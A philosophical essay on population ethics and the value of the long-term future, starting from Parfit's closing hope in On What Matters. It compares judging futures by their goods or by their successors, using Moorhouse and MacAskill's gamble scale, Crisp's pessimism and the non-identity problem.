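# Judging the value of a future by its goods or by its successors, and what makes a goal worth it

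## The question and where it comes from

The third volume of Derek Parfit's *On What Matters* (2017) ends with the long-term future of humanity, or of whatever comes after humanity. Parfit was a British moral philosopher who worked for more than forty years on population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. Most of the book defends the belief that some things really do matter. He says which things matter most only in the last page or so, and he closes with a hope about beings who may live long after everyone now alive. That hope raises a problem in axiology, the part of philosophy that deals with what is good in itself and which outcomes are better than others. The problem is what would make such a future good if nobody can say what will be in it.

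### What Parfit wrote

Parfit begins with the present. Rich people could easily prevent much of the suffering of the poorest, and he thinks they ought to hand over at least a tenth of what they inherit or earn. He then turns to the risks to humanity's survival, and from there the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If humanity gets through the next few centuries, "our descendants or successors" could put an end to these risks by spreading through the galaxy.
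2. Life can be terrible or wonderful, and people will have more and more power to make it good.
3. Human history may have only just begun, so future humans, "or supra-humans", may achieve great goods that nobody alive today can imagine.
4. If there are no other rational beings in the Universe, it matters even more whether we have descendants or successors in the billions of years available.
5. Some of these successors might live lives and make worlds that give everyone, even those who suffered most, "reasons to be glad that the Universe exists", though "failing to justify past suffering".

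Parfit hedges nearly every verb here with "could", "may" or "might", and the last step is about only *some* successors. Discussing a similar sentence from Parfit's previous volume, Andreas Mogensen (2023) notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that "might" is much weaker than "will". A pessimist could accept all five steps and still expect things to go badly.

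In the last step, Parfit concedes that a wonderful future would not justify the suffering that came before it. He claims only that it could give people, even the worst-off, a reason to be glad. Whether the worst-off really could be glad is a hard question.

### No named goods, no named successors

Parfit gives no example of the great goods, and he is just as unspecific about the beings. He twice writes "descendants or successors" and once "future humans, or supra-humans", but he never says whether "successors" and "supra-humans" means our own remote offspring, something we build, or something whose only connection to us is that it comes later.

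Parfit's lack of examples is excusable, because any good he could describe would be imaginable. But he could have named some imaginable goods, as he had 33 years earlier near the end of *Reasons and Persons* (1984). There he compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the step from 99% to 100% was a far bigger loss than the step from peace to 99%, though most people think the opposite. He thought so because civilisation is only a few thousand years old and the Earth will stay habitable for at least another billion years. If all of that possible history were a day, what has happened so far would take up a fraction of a second. He then named the goods that would be lost, and the beings who would have enjoyed them are plainly human. Classical utilitarians would point to a vast sum of happiness, while people who see little value in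 the mere sum of happiness would point to the sciences, the arts and progress towards a just worldwide community.

In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), "our descendants" are the ones who spread through the galaxy. The word "successors" appears there in a remark about our growing power to transform "ourselves and our successors". In 2017, the successors themselves may spread through the galaxy. So over three decades Parfit stopped naming the goods and allowed that the beings might not be human. This direction is fairly clear, though these are short closing passages and it would be rash to build a theory of Parfit's development on them.

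Parfit's other late writing doesn't specify what our successors could achieve either. On 1 January 2017, the day before he died, he submitted an unfinished paper, published as *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles* (2017). It opens with a case in which everyone chooses to live for a thousand years but have no children, after which human history ends. He thinks this would probably be very much worse than continuing, given what our successors could achieve over the next million or billion years. The closest he comes to describing these achievements is to say that our successors would be able to prevent most human suffering, but that would remove something bad and leaves open what the new goods are.

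Parfit gave a partial list earlier in his career, which Beard and Kaczmarek describe in *On Theory X and What Matters Most*. His "Best Things in Life" were the best creative activity, the best aesthetic experience, the best relationships between people, and whatever else does most to make life worth living. He was not satisfied with the theory he built on this idea and even called it "crazy". Beard and Kaczmarek also quote his regret that he had said so little about what matters in a book titled *On What Matters*. He hoped to say more in a fourth volume, but as far as they could determine, no version of it survives.

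Even the few achievements Parfit named are open to dispute. In 1984 he expected the greatest progress of all in non-religious ethics, which he considered a very young subject. Michael Rosen replies in *Non-Religious Ethics?* (2013) that secular people also disagree among themselves about life and death, justice and equality, so the retreat of religion may not lead to agreement. If Rosen is right, progress in ethics is much less certain than Parfit hoped.

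It is therefore unclear whether the hope in the 2017 passage is for the goods or for the successors. If it is for the goods, the successors matter because they will achieve and enjoy them. If it is for the successors, what matters is that our line, or at least rational life, goes on.

The fourth step is some evidence that Parfit cares about the goods. He says that it matters *even more* whether we have successors if nobody else in the Universe is rational. This makes sense if he cares about the goods, since other rational beings might achieve them without us. It is harder to explain if what counts is that the successors are *ours*, because our line would end just as completely whether or not other rational beings existed. The final step also favours the goods, because he ties the gladness to what the successors' lives and worlds are like, and their mere existence would not be enough. But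 someone who cares about rational life as such, wherever it is found, can explain the fourth step equally well, so the evidence favours the goods without settling the matter.

### Some terms

Suppose somebody buys a train ticket to spend an afternoon with a friend. The ticket has *instrumental value*, the value a thing has because of what it leads to, so it is worth very little if the friend cancels. The afternoon has *final value*, the value a thing has for its own sake. Many things have both kinds of value. A woman may swim because she enjoys it and also because it stops her back from hurting.

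*Goods* are whatever makes a future better in itself. The usual candidates are happiness, knowledge, friendship and beauty. Most things sold in shops, such as flour and batteries, are not goods in this sense, because people want them for their uses.

*Successors* are whoever comes after us and shapes the future, whether or not they are human or descended from us. When a baker gives up her shop, her successor may be her daughter, a stranger who buys the lease or the rival who drove her out of business, but only the daughter is her descendant. Mogensen describes two possible futures. In one, there are no human bodies but billions of emulated minds, which are computer simulations derived from scans of human brains, with a psychology much like ours. In the other, a new species gains mastery over the living world, perhaps at our expense. He thinks that whether to count such a future as the survival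 of humanity depends on why one wanted humanity to survive. Both the emulated minds and the new species are successors, whether or not we would welcome them.

*Capability* is the power of a society to bring about what it chooses, through wealth, knowledge, technology and coordination. A town that once needed twenty years to build a bridge and now needs one has become more capable, wherever the bridge goes. William MacAskill's *Are We Living at the Hinge of History?* (2020) quotes the astronomer Carl Sagan, who pointed out that people can use knowledge of the laws of nature both to save lives and to take them. Parfit's second step is about capability because he speaks of a growing power to make life good, which a society can have without using.

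A civilisation's *trajectory* is the course it takes over the long run, as opposed to its state at one time. Two patients may both have a temperature of 38 degrees this morning, but if one fever is rising and the other falling, they are in the same state on different trajectories. A doctor cares about the difference because of how each patient will be tomorrow. It is less obvious whether a civilisation's direction could matter apart from where it leads.

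### Two futures

Two imagined futures make it easier to see what someone is valuing when they share Parfit's hope.

In the **Steady Future**, ten billion people are alive at any time. They live long, healthy, friendly lives, and this goes on for a million years. Their powers do not grow, so the doctors and engineers of the final century can do only what those of the first century could. If each life lasts a hundred years, this future contains about a hundred trillion lives. A person today would recognise the good things in it, such as meals with friends, music and children growing up.

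In the **Growing Future**, unknown successors increase their powers every century and pursue things we cannot describe. There is no stated point at which they stop. If a single number could measure their powers (which is doubtful), and it grew by only one per cent a century, it would be more than 10^43 times as large after a million years. Such growth may well be physically impossible, but even a small part of it would take the successors well beyond what our present projects prepare us to describe.

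Parfit's last page, with its increasing power, supra-humans and unimaginable achievements, sounds much more like the Growing Future. But Parfit writes of beings who achieve *goods*, so what they achieve is good by definition, and the uncertainty is about what it is and whether it will happen. In the Growing Future the successors only *pursue things*, which may be wonderful, pointless or horrible. Anyone who approves of the Growing Future because it resembles Parfit's hope has assumed that what the successors pursue is good, which isn't part of the description.

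The descriptions can also mislead. A million years of friendly lives takes only a few sentences to describe, which can make the Steady Future sound duller than it would be to live in. The Growing Future is barely described, and people tend to fill in the missing details with their own hopes or fears.

The two futures also differ in who lives in them, what they do, and whether their powers grow, so preferring one shows little about the reason for the preference. Someone may prefer the Steady Future because its people are human, because its goods are known, or because she distrusts power whose purpose nobody can state. To find out which, we can change one feature at a time. We could put the unknown successors into the Steady Future, where these strange beings would live long, healthy, friendly lives at a constant level of power. If she still prefers it, she was probably not choosing it for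 its human inhabitants. Or we could have our own great-great-grandchildren begin the Growing Future and bring up each generation after them. If she now likes it much better, though its pursuits are as obscure as before, she cares who the successors are.

### Four questions

Parfit's hope leaves four questions open, and the two futures give different trouble on each.

- Should we judge a future by the goods in it or by the beings who live in it? In the Steady Future both are familiar, so there is little pressure to choose. In the Growing Future neither is, and someone who wants to call it good has to say which of the two they are relying on.
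- What is capability for? The successors in the Growing Future can do more every century. If nobody can say what they will do with it, it is unclear whether the increase is itself a reason to prefer their future.
- How can anyone value a process without an end? A bridge is worth building partly because one day it will stand. The Growing Future has no such day, and the Steady Future, though it lasts for a limited time, is not on its way to anything either.
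- What does "worth it" mean? A reviewer in The New York Review of Books remarked on how rarely academic philosophers ask whether human history has been worth it. Parfit did ask in 2011, and was inclined to say yes about the past, at least if one counts only happiness and suffering. But Mogensen separates that question from another. One can ask whether all of history, past suffering included, is better than nothing of value or disvalue ever having existed. Or one can take the past as given and ask whether it is better for humanity to continue. Someone who thinks the past was terrible could answer no to the first and yes to the second.

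## Judging a future by the goods it contains

If Parfit's hope is for goods, then a future's value is the value of what it contains. Someone who takes this view lists the things that have final value, estimates how much of each a future contains, and ranks futures by the result. When she isn't sure how a future will turn out, she multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adds the products to get the future's *expected value*. Her list has to include bads such as suffering, or a future full of torture would rank equal to an empty one. She cares who the successors are only in so far as it affects the goods and bads, and critics object that this treats the successors as mere containers of value.

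### What to count and how to combine it

Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists count only pleasant and unpleasant experiences. Others count getting what one wants, or think that knowledge, friendship and the appreciation of beauty matter whether or not they feel good. The disagreement makes little practical difference today, because money, health and education help people on any of these accounts. But Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) point out in *No Easy Eutopia* that a very advanced civilisation could design new kinds of beings, and then the choice of account would matter a lot. It might fill the future with "happiness machines" that feel bliss but have no real autonomy and never grow. A hedonist could think this the best future of all, while someone who values knowledge and friendship could think it contained almost nothing of value. The Steady Future does fairly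 well on every account, since its people are healthy and have friends and music, but the Growing Future might turn out to be full of happiness machines.

It is also unclear how to combine the goods of different lives. Suppose one future has 10 billion people with a wellbeing of 10 each, and another has 100 billion people with a wellbeing of 2 each. Someone who adds up all the wellbeing prefers the larger population, by 200 billion to 100 billion. Someone who counts only each person's wellbeing above a critical level of 1.5 prefers the smaller one, by 85 billion to 50 billion.

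Adding up lives one at a time also ignores how they differ. Cosmos Institute's *Optimization and its Discontents* describes one future in which people live varied, fulfilling lives, and another in which a designer has found the life that scores highest for wellbeing and given it to everyone. If only total wellbeing counts, the second future is better, though most people would probably prefer the first. We could add variety to the list of goods, but variety is a property of the whole population rather than part of anyone's life.

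Some goods may be worth little without others. Great knowledge, for example, may be worth nothing in a world where nobody is conscious. The value of a future therefore seems more like the product of its goods than their sum.

Views also differ on whether the value of a future has a ceiling. On an *unbounded* view, value can rise without limit as the goods increase, and a process that never stops then raises a separate problem about infinite totals. On a *bounded* view, extra goods add less and less value as the future approaches the ceiling.

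### Measuring value with gambles

To claim that one future is twice as good as another, we need a unit. Moorhouse and MacAskill get theirs from gambles. They give a value of 0 to extinction, by which they mean that humans die out and no morally valuable successor replaces them. They give a value of 1 to a *best feasible future*, which is as good as the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. For any future *F* in between, they ask what chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be exactly as good as getting *F* for certain. That chance is the value of *F*:

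The value of a future *F*, written *v(F)*, is *p* when *F* is exactly as good as a gamble with probability *p* of the best feasible future and probability *1 − p* of extinction.

So if a fifty-fifty gamble is exactly as good as *F*, *F* is half as good as the best future. They call a future "mostly great" if its value is above 0.5 and a "eutopia" if it is above 0.9.

This only works if the comparisons obey the axioms that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern used for expected utility. Any two prospects must be comparable, so someone who thinks a world of monks and a world of artists can't be ranked at all can't use the scale. Another axiom, *continuity*, rules out any outcome so terrible that even the tiniest chance of it would spoil an otherwise good gamble. Some pessimists, discussed below, believe in such outcomes.

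Moorhouse and MacAskill's test case is a *common-sense utopia*. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all of them wonderfully happy and free to do almost anything that harms nobody. War has ended, nature has recovered, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. This future resembles the Steady Future, but has ten times as many people, and science keeps advancing. In *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (2025), a summary of the paper, they ask whether we should prefer this utopia for certain or a gamble with a 10 per cent chance of a best-case future and a 90 per cent chance of extinction within a few hundred years. Their intuition strongly favours the utopia, which would make it worth more than 0.1, but they conclude that this intuition is mistaken.

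Thinking that the gamble is better doesn't commit anyone to taking it, since it may still be wrong to impose such a risk on other people. And a future worth 0.001 on this scale could be wonderful by any ordinary standard, because its value is small only relative to the best feasible future, which is much better.

### When one flaw costs most of the value

One possible reason so many pleasant futures score badly is that a future's value is the product of several factors, such as happiness, autonomy and variety, each scored from 0 to 1. If ten factors score 0.8 each, their product is 0.8^10, or about 0.11, so a future that does well in every respect would have only about a ninth of the value of a perfect one. If one of the ten falls to 0.1, the average is still 0.73, but the product drops to about 0.013. If all ten had the same score, it would have to be about 0.93 for the product to reach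 0.5.

Moorhouse and MacAskill also let the scores vary at random. Each of five factors independently receives a score between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely. The average score is 0.5, but the average product is 2^−5, or about 0.03. A future at the 99.9th percentile is worth about 0.48, while one at the 75th percentile is worth only 0.034.

This result depends heavily on the assumption that the factors are independent. A society wise enough to treat digital minds well is probably more likely to choose a sensible population size. If all five factors always had the same score, the expected product would be 1/6, more than five times as high as under independence, even though no factor had improved on average. Moorhouse makes this point himself in the discussion under the summary.

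In the same discussion, the researcher Carl Shulman objects that if value is this fragile, fixing one factor won't help much, because the others will still be wrong. In the example above, raising one factor from 0.8 to 1 increases the product only from 0.107 to 0.134. MacAskill replies that it depends how many factors there are. He agrees with Shulman if there are a hundred, but says that with five there may be a lot to gain, and that some actions might improve all the factors together. So the more factors there are, the more a great future depends on improving them all at once, for example through better collective judgement.

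The evidence for the product model comes mostly from examples. Past societies practised slavery and the subjugation of women, often without seeing anything wrong. Today tens of billions of farmed animals live in misery every year, which may cancel out most or all of the gains in human wellbeing. Someone whose life goes well in every way except for chronic pain may be closer to the median in wellbeing than to the luckiest people. These examples show that a single flaw can do enormous damage, but they don't show that goods multiply. The animals' suffering looks more like something to subtract. Under a strict product, a future also has no value if any one factor is zero, which may be right for consciousness but is hard to believe about beauty. A world of happy, well-informed friends with nothing beautiful in it would be missing something, but it would still be far better than extinction.

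A more serious objection is that the model leaves out futures worse than nothing. If every factor lies between 0 and 1, so does the product, and the worst possible future is worth almost zero. But a civilisation could spread misery across the galaxy. The model has to count bads separately rather than as negative factors, because two negative factors multiply to a positive number, and two moral disasters would then make a good future.

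The gamble scale itself allows negative values. Suppose an 80 per cent chance of the best feasible future and a 20 per cent chance of some terrible future are together exactly as good as extinction. Then the terrible future is worth −4, because 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−4) = 0. Even a 5 per cent chance of it can make extinction the better option. If the other 95 per cent is the ten-factor future worth 0.107, the expected value is about −0.10, which is below extinction's value of 0.

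In *Better Futures*, the collection that includes the paper, MacAskill (2025) replies that he is deliberately concentrating on making good futures better, and grants that preventing vast suffering might be the top priority on some values. He estimates that bads deserve roughly 4 to 10 times the weight of goods. He still suspects that making good futures better is usually more important, because he expects people to miss chances to create goods more often than they create bads, and because vast future suffering is hard to prevent. This is a reasonable defence of his choice of topic, but it doesn't repair the product model. We can use that model to compare good futures, but not to judge whether the future as a whole is worth hoping for.

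### Which moral views are hard to please

Moorhouse and MacAskill give a second argument that doesn't depend on the product model. They assume that people in the future try no harder than people do today to bring about whatever is best, and ask how often a mostly great future would come about anyway. Whether better-informed successors would try harder, and find the right goods, is a separate question. They call a moral view *easygoing* if it counts a wide range of futures as close to the best, and *fussy* if it counts very few. They argue that nearly all plausible views are fussy.

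The most plausible unbounded views are *linear*, on which twice as many galaxies, used equally well, are twice as good. About 20 billion galaxies are within reach, so an ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of the value of the best feasible future. Even a society that filled them all could fall far short, because the best use of a galaxy may be vastly better than almost any other. As evidence that goods vary this much, they quote Bertrand Russell on love and Dostoevsky on the bliss before his epileptic fits. Each claimed he would give up years of life for the experience. They also cite a survey in which more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This evidence is fairly weak. They admit that the two writers were probably exaggerating, and intensity isn't the same as value.

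A ceiling on value makes a view easier to satisfy only if the ceiling applies to the difference that *we* make and is low enough for us to get near it. If it applies to the whole Universe, which probably contains a vast number of other civilisations, then everything humanity does is a tiny change to an enormous total. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so in practice the view is linear again.

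Even then, we have to decide whether to apply the ceiling before or after subtracting the bads. Let one unit be the goods of a common-sense utopia around a single star, and let *x* units have a value of *x*/(1 + *x*), so the utopia is halfway to a ceiling of 1. Bads are valued the same way, with a minus sign. Suppose a civilisation has 1,000 units of goods and 10 of bads.

- If we subtract first, there are 990 units left, and the value is 990/991, or about 0.999.
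- If we score the goods and bads separately, the value is 1,000/1,001 − 10/11, or about 0.09.

If goods and bads are scored separately, the value of the goods soon nears its ceiling, and even a few bads do great harm. In Moorhouse and MacAskill's example, a civilisation that fills all 10^22 stars within reach fails to be mostly great because one part in 10^22 of what it does is bad. A view that subtracts bads from goods first is easygoing, but it has a strange consequence, which they call scale-tipping. If millions of galaxies of goods exactly balance millions of galaxies of bads, the total is zero, and adding one small utopia around one star raises the future's value from no better than extinction to halfway to the ceiling.

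In a comment on the summary, OscarD suggests avoiding scale-tipping by multiplying average wellbeing by a function of population that rises more and more slowly. A small utopia would then hardly change the average. MacAskill agrees that this works and notes that the economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed something similar. But he thinks the view would still have to be about the difference we make, and would probably make near-term extinction look very good, since it limits how good a future can be but not how bad.

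The case against easygoing views therefore depends on which strange result one would rather accept. Moorhouse and MacAskill reject scale-tipping because it is counterintuitive, but the conclusion that a common-sense utopia is worth less than a 10 per cent chance of something better is also counterintuitive, as they say themselves. Someone who finds the second result harder to accept can reasonably keep an easygoing view, though their survey shows that such a view also has strange implications.

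### Goods that nobody knows about

Parfit hoped the future would also contain goods that nobody can imagine. Our ancestors ten million years ago would presumably have listed food, warmth and grooming as goods, but not music or mathematics, so it would be surprising if our list of goods were complete.

Suppose the known goods in a future are worth 1 unit, and there is a 1 per cent chance that it also contains goods worth 1,000 times as much. The unknown goods add 0.01 × 1,000 = 10 units to its expected value, ten times as much as the known goods. If the chance is one in 100,000, they add only 0.01 units. Nobody has evidence that could distinguish these two probabilities, and the figure of 1,000 is also a guess, so the ranking of futures depends almost entirely on made-up numbers.

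Unknown evils would cancel out unknown goods only if the two were almost exactly balanced. In a footnote to *Pessimism about the Future*, the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp (2022) suggests that we can treat them as equally likely, and so as cancelling out. But having no idea which is likelier isn't the same as knowing that they are equally likely, and even a small difference matters. If the chance of the goods is 1 per cent and the chance of equally great evils is 0.9 per cent, the difference is worth 0.001 × 1,000 = 1 unit, as much as all the known goods put together. One reason to doubt that the chances are equal is that people generally try to bring about good things and avoid bad ones, which favours the goods. On the other hand, if bads deserve 4 times the weight of goods, as at the lower end of MacAskill's estimate, equal chances of 1 per cent give 10 − 40 = −30 units.

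A low ceiling on value is better at limiting the weight of unknown goods. Suppose the known goods are worth 1 unit and already take us halfway to the ceiling. Unknown goods can then add at most 1 more unit, and a 1 per cent chance of that is worth only 0.01 units. But it is odd to be confident about how much goods can matter when we can't imagine what they are. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure of the low ceiling and gives the other 10 per cent to an unbounded view, which also values the known goods at 1 unit but gives the unknown goods an expected value of 10. The unbounded view then contributes 0.1 × 10 = 1 unit for the unknown goods, which again makes them worth as much as the known ones.

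She could avoid this by assuming that both views agree on how much better the best feasible future is than extinction, which would scale down every value on the unbounded view. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this is a mistake. Around the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the part of the Universe within reach was over a billion times larger than anyone had thought. Under this method, anyone who learned this would have had to cut the weight of the unbounded view to less than a billionth of what it had been. It would be absurd for a discovery about galaxies to settle an ethical argument in this way.

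A ceiling on goods also doesn't limit how much unknown evils count unless there is a floor as well. Without a floor, a 1 per cent chance of an evil 1,000 times greater than any known good still lowers the expected value by 10 units, and the ceiling rules out any unknown good of that size that could offset it. Bergström (1978), in *The Consequences of Pessimism*, defends roughly this kind of view. He thinks that as long as everyone is happy, it matters little how many people there are, but the more people suffer, the worse it is. Many happy generations would therefore do little more than one to make up for past suffering.

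### Suffering that no good can outweigh

Crisp asks whether some suffering is so bad that no amount of good could make up for it. He imagines an asteroid that would instantly destroy all sentient life on Earth and prevent it from evolving again. Optimists think this would be bad overall, agnostics aren't sure, and pessimists think it would be good. Crisp argues that the pessimists' view is at least as reasonable as the other two, though he doesn't claim that it is right.

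The argument relies on *discontinuities* in value. Some people think that reading a Jane Austen novel is worth more than any number of cold lemonades on hot days. Others think that a year of agony is worse than any number of years with a sore hangnail. If two goods can differ in this way, and so can two bads, Crisp sees no reason to rule out a bad that no quantity of good could outweigh. His candidate is an hour of severe torture by electric shock, including the terror and humiliation. He thinks it is as reasonable to say that no amount of pleasure could outweigh this as to say that some amount could, and he says the same of knowledge, relationships and beauty.

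One objection starts from a series of hours of pain, running from a hangnail to torture, each only slightly worse than the one before. Somewhere in the series, a slightly higher voltage would have to turn a pain that goods can outweigh into one that they can't. Crisp replies that we can know that one man is bald and another isn't without knowing how many hairs mark the boundary. This shows that a distinction can be real without a sharp boundary, but it doesn't quite remove the worry, because the fate of the world could depend on a few volts, whereas very little depends on exactly where baldness begins.

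Another objection involves splitting the hour of torture into separate seconds. Suppose someone could live happily for as long as she liked, provided she felt all 3,600 seconds, spread very far apart. Choosing death instead looks like a mistake. Crisp replies that the objector may be underestimating how bad the scattered seconds are in total. He also says that much of the horror of torture is dread of the next few minutes, which nobody can appreciate by thinking about one second at a time. The second reply is more convincing, and a pessimist who relies on it could perhaps admit that the scattered seconds are less bad than the hour.

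Most people who make these judgements have never been tortured. Crisp suspects that torture survivors would agree with the pessimist more often, though he admits that nobody has tested this. He adds that even survivors may underrate agony, because they may not remember how bad it was.

If Crisp's pessimist is right, unknown goods can't change the ranking, because no amount of ordinary goods, imaginable or not, could outweigh torture. But Crisp allows that some good might be so great that it outweighs any amount of bad. He finds this less plausible than the claim about torture, though he thinks optimism based on it would be no less reasonable than pessimism. Someone who shares Parfit's hope could appeal to an unimaginable good of this kind.

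A strict pessimist also can't use the gamble scale. If even the smallest chance of torture makes a prospect worse than extinction, whatever else it offers, the continuity axiom fails. Moorhouse and MacAskill's survey therefore leaves this view out. A milder version fits the scale. It holds that torture is bad by a finite amount and that the total value of all goods is capped below that amount. It judges any future certain to contain an hour of torture the same way, but allows a good enough future to be worth a small risk of one.

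### The Steady and Growing Futures

Moorhouse and MacAskill give the common-sense utopia an illustrative value of 0.8 on a bounded view and 0.0001 on an unbounded one. Suppose the Steady Future has the same values, and the Growing Future has a 1 per cent chance of being the best feasible future, worth 1, and is otherwise worth nothing. The Growing Future then has an expected value of 0.01 on either view. This makes it 100 times better than the Steady Future on the unbounded view, but the Steady Future is 80 times better on the bounded view. Two people could therefore agree about every fact and about which things are good, but rank these futures differently because they disagree about whether value has an upper limit.

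Even a small chance that the Growing Future goes horribly wrong can make the Steady Future better on both views. If the worst feasible future is worth −1, a 1 per cent chance of it brings the Growing Future's expected value down to zero. If value has a ceiling but no floor, and the worst feasible future is worth −10,000, a one-in-a-million chance is enough.

The product model gives the Steady Future a lower value. Suppose there are ten factors, and this future scores 0.95 on eight of them but only 0.1 on scale and 0.1 on discovery. Multiplying the scores gives a value below 0.01. Its people might never notice anything missing, since they would have everything they wanted.

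Crisp's pessimist would compare the two futures mostly by the torture they contain. The description of the Steady Future doesn't mention any, but that future contains about a hundred trillion lives. If even one life in a trillion includes an hour of torture, the total is about a hundred hours, and the pessimist would prefer an empty world. He might even prefer the Growing Future to the Steady one if he thought the successors would use their growing powers to end torture permanently, though he would also have to consider what else they might do with those powers.

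## Judging a future by who lives in it

When someone ranks futures by their goods, the successors play only a supporting part. Somebody has to feel the happiness and enjoy the friendships, but it makes no difference who. People who dislike this say that the successors matter too, and they can mean at least three things by it:

- Successors matter as *beneficiaries*. A future is good because it is good for the beings who live in it.
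- Successors matter as *heirs*. A future is good because somebody carries on the things that we value.
- Successors matter as *admirable beings*. A future is good because those who live in it are wise, kind or otherwise excellent, even if they have nothing to do with us.

Whether a future is good for its inhabitants is a separate question from whether they are admirable or are our heirs. If cheerful, incurious creatures took over the Earth and let every library rot, the future could be very good for them, though they would be neither our heirs nor especially admirable. A brave and brilliant species that lived in constant pain might be admirable, but its future would be terrible for its members.

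### Are successors only containers?

The best-known version of the container objection is in *The Case for Animal Rights* (1983), by the American philosopher Tom Regan. He compared the individual, as utilitarians see it, to a cup that can hold sweet or bitter liquid. On this view, only the liquid has value, so if we could pour it into another cup and add a few sweet drops, we would lose nothing by throwing the first cup away. Applied to whole futures, the objection is that someone who counts only goods would see no loss if one population painlessly disappeared and a slightly happier one took its place.

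Regan argues instead that any being with experiences, desires and a welfare of its own has a value that doesn't depend on how happy or useful it is. This is a strong reason not to kill beings who exist. The implications for beings who don't exist yet are much less clear, as is whether a future with more such beings would be better.

Richard Yetter Chappell replies in *Value Receptacles* (2015) that utilitarians don't have to think of people as containers for happiness. A father usually wants his daughter to be happy because he cares about her, rather than because he values happiness in general. A utilitarian can care about everyone in this way, and want more happiness because she cares about the people who would have it.

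Chappell also denies that a utilitarian must treat people as interchangeable. Someone choosing between two twenty-pound notes has no reason to feel torn, because either will buy the same things. But someone who can save only one of two drowning strangers does have a reason, even if saving either would be equally good, and should regret the other's death. Chappell explains the difference by arguing that each person's welfare has final value separately, rather than as a portion of total welfare. He calls this view *token-pluralistic utilitarianism*.

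This seems to me a good answer to the charge that utilitarians don't care about individuals, but it doesn't change how they rank outcomes. Chappell's utilitarian would grieve for the people who had gone if a slightly happier population replaced the present one, but she would still think the replacement an improvement. Anyone who thinks it would make things no better needs a different view. The reply also works best for people who already exist. The father has a daughter to care about, but nobody can identify the successors who will live in a million years, and who they will be depends partly on what we do now.

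### Choices that decide who exists

A person grows from a particular egg and sperm, so if her parents had conceived a child a month later, they would have had somebody else. Even small changes to people's lives affect when they conceive and with whom. These effects spread, and after a few centuries two different policies would have led to completely different populations. This creates what Parfit called the *non-identity problem*.

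He explains it with an imagined woman, Clare, who can conceive a child now or wait two months. If she conceives now, the child will have a disease with no symptoms until it kills him at forty. If she waits, she will have a different child, who will live to eighty. Most people think she should wait. But if she doesn't, it is hard to say whom she has harmed. The child who dies at forty has a life well worth living, and he would never have existed if she had waited.

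Parfit argues that if Clare acts wrongly, it isn't because she violates her child's rights or fails to respect him. He compares her with Sarah. Any child Sarah had would die at forty, and most people think it wouldn't be wrong for her to have one. Yet she treats her child exactly as Clare treats hers, so if Clare acts wrongly, it must be because of the other child she could have had instead.

The same thing happens on a larger scale. Suppose a community chooses a cheap energy policy that warms the planet, and the resulting floods and droughts kill many people centuries later. The policy isn't worse for any of those people, since they would never have been born under the more expensive alternative. And if benefiting somebody means leaving her better off than she would otherwise have been, we can't say that choosing the Steady Future over the Growing Future would benefit the people who live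 in it, because they would not otherwise have existed.

Some philosophers accept the awkward result. David Boonin argues that an act that is worse for nobody can't be wrong, even if it gains us only a slightly higher standard of living and leads to a toxic leak that kills tens of thousands of people five hundred years later. He admits this is implausible but thinks the other solutions are worse. Parfit replies that it is wrong to make things go much worse when an alternative would have been worse for nobody, violated no rights and had no other moral flaw. This seems right about Clare, who only has to wait two months.

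David Velleman, in *Persons in Prospect*, thinks the problem would remain even if our choices didn't affect who is born. Suppose a nuclear war in 2150 kills people who would have been born whether or not the world had banned nuclear weapons in 2015. Velleman denies that the failure to ban them harmed these people, though most of us would say it did. He thinks I am connected to my future self because I can form hopes and plans that that self will later remember as his own. I have no such connection with the person I would have been if history had taken a different turn before my birth, so I didn't miss out on that person's better luck. Velleman infers that nothing done before a person is born can harm or benefit her. He thinks we owe future people respect for their humanity, whoever they are and however many there are, and that it is a mistake to think of this as providing for their welfare.

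I find the inference hard to accept. If a factory poisons a river and a child born ten years later falls ill from the water, we would naturally say that the factory harmed her. And if what we owe to future people doesn't depend on how many there are, we can't use it to judge whether having successors would be better than having none.

A less radical response is to say that one outcome is worse than another when it is worse for somebody who would exist in both. This leads in a circle. In one of Parfit's examples, there are three possible outcomes, and only two of the three people exist in each:

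- In A, Tom lives to 60 and Dick lives to 80.
- In B, Tom lives to 80 and Harry lives to 60.
- In C, Harry lives to 80 and Dick lives to 60.

Futures A, B and C are surely equally good, since in each of them one person lives to 80 and another lives to 60. But comparing two futures only by how well the people who exist in both do gives a circular ranking. Only Tom exists in both A and B, and he does better in B, so B is better than A. Only Harry exists in both B and C, and he does better in C, so C is better than B. Only Dick exists in both C and A, and he does better in A, so A is better than C.

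### Good for someone, though better for nobody

Parfit's own solution starts from the idea of an *existential benefit*, which he takes from Jeff McMahan. Coming to exist with a life worth living is good for a person, but it isn't *better* for her than never existing, because if she had never existed, there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. Parfit thinks a benefit doesn't have to be better than an alternative. Having friends, for example, is good in itself, not only in comparison with loneliness.

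Harms make it more convincing that existing can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing. Suppose Sam would suffer for fifty years if he existed. Almost everyone agrees that it would be bad for him to exist, although never existing wouldn't have been better for him. If existence can be bad for someone in this way, it is difficult to see why it can't also be good for someone in the same way. Parfit allows that our reasons not to harm people may be stronger than our reasons to benefit them, but says this is only a difference of degree.

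Existential benefits allow him to state the *Wide Principle*. One outcome is in one way worse than another if it is less good for people, meaning that it benefits the people in it less than the other would have benefited the people in that one. Clare's child gets forty years of life, and the child she could have had instead would have got eighty. The principle is still about what is good for people, but it can apply even when nobody is worse off than they would otherwise have been.

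When the outcomes contain different numbers of people, "benefits people more" is ambiguous. It could mean that the total benefit is greater or that each person gets more. Parfit's *Wide Dual Principle* counts both:

- An outcome is in one way better if it gives people a greater total sum of benefits.
- An outcome is in another way better if it benefits each person more.

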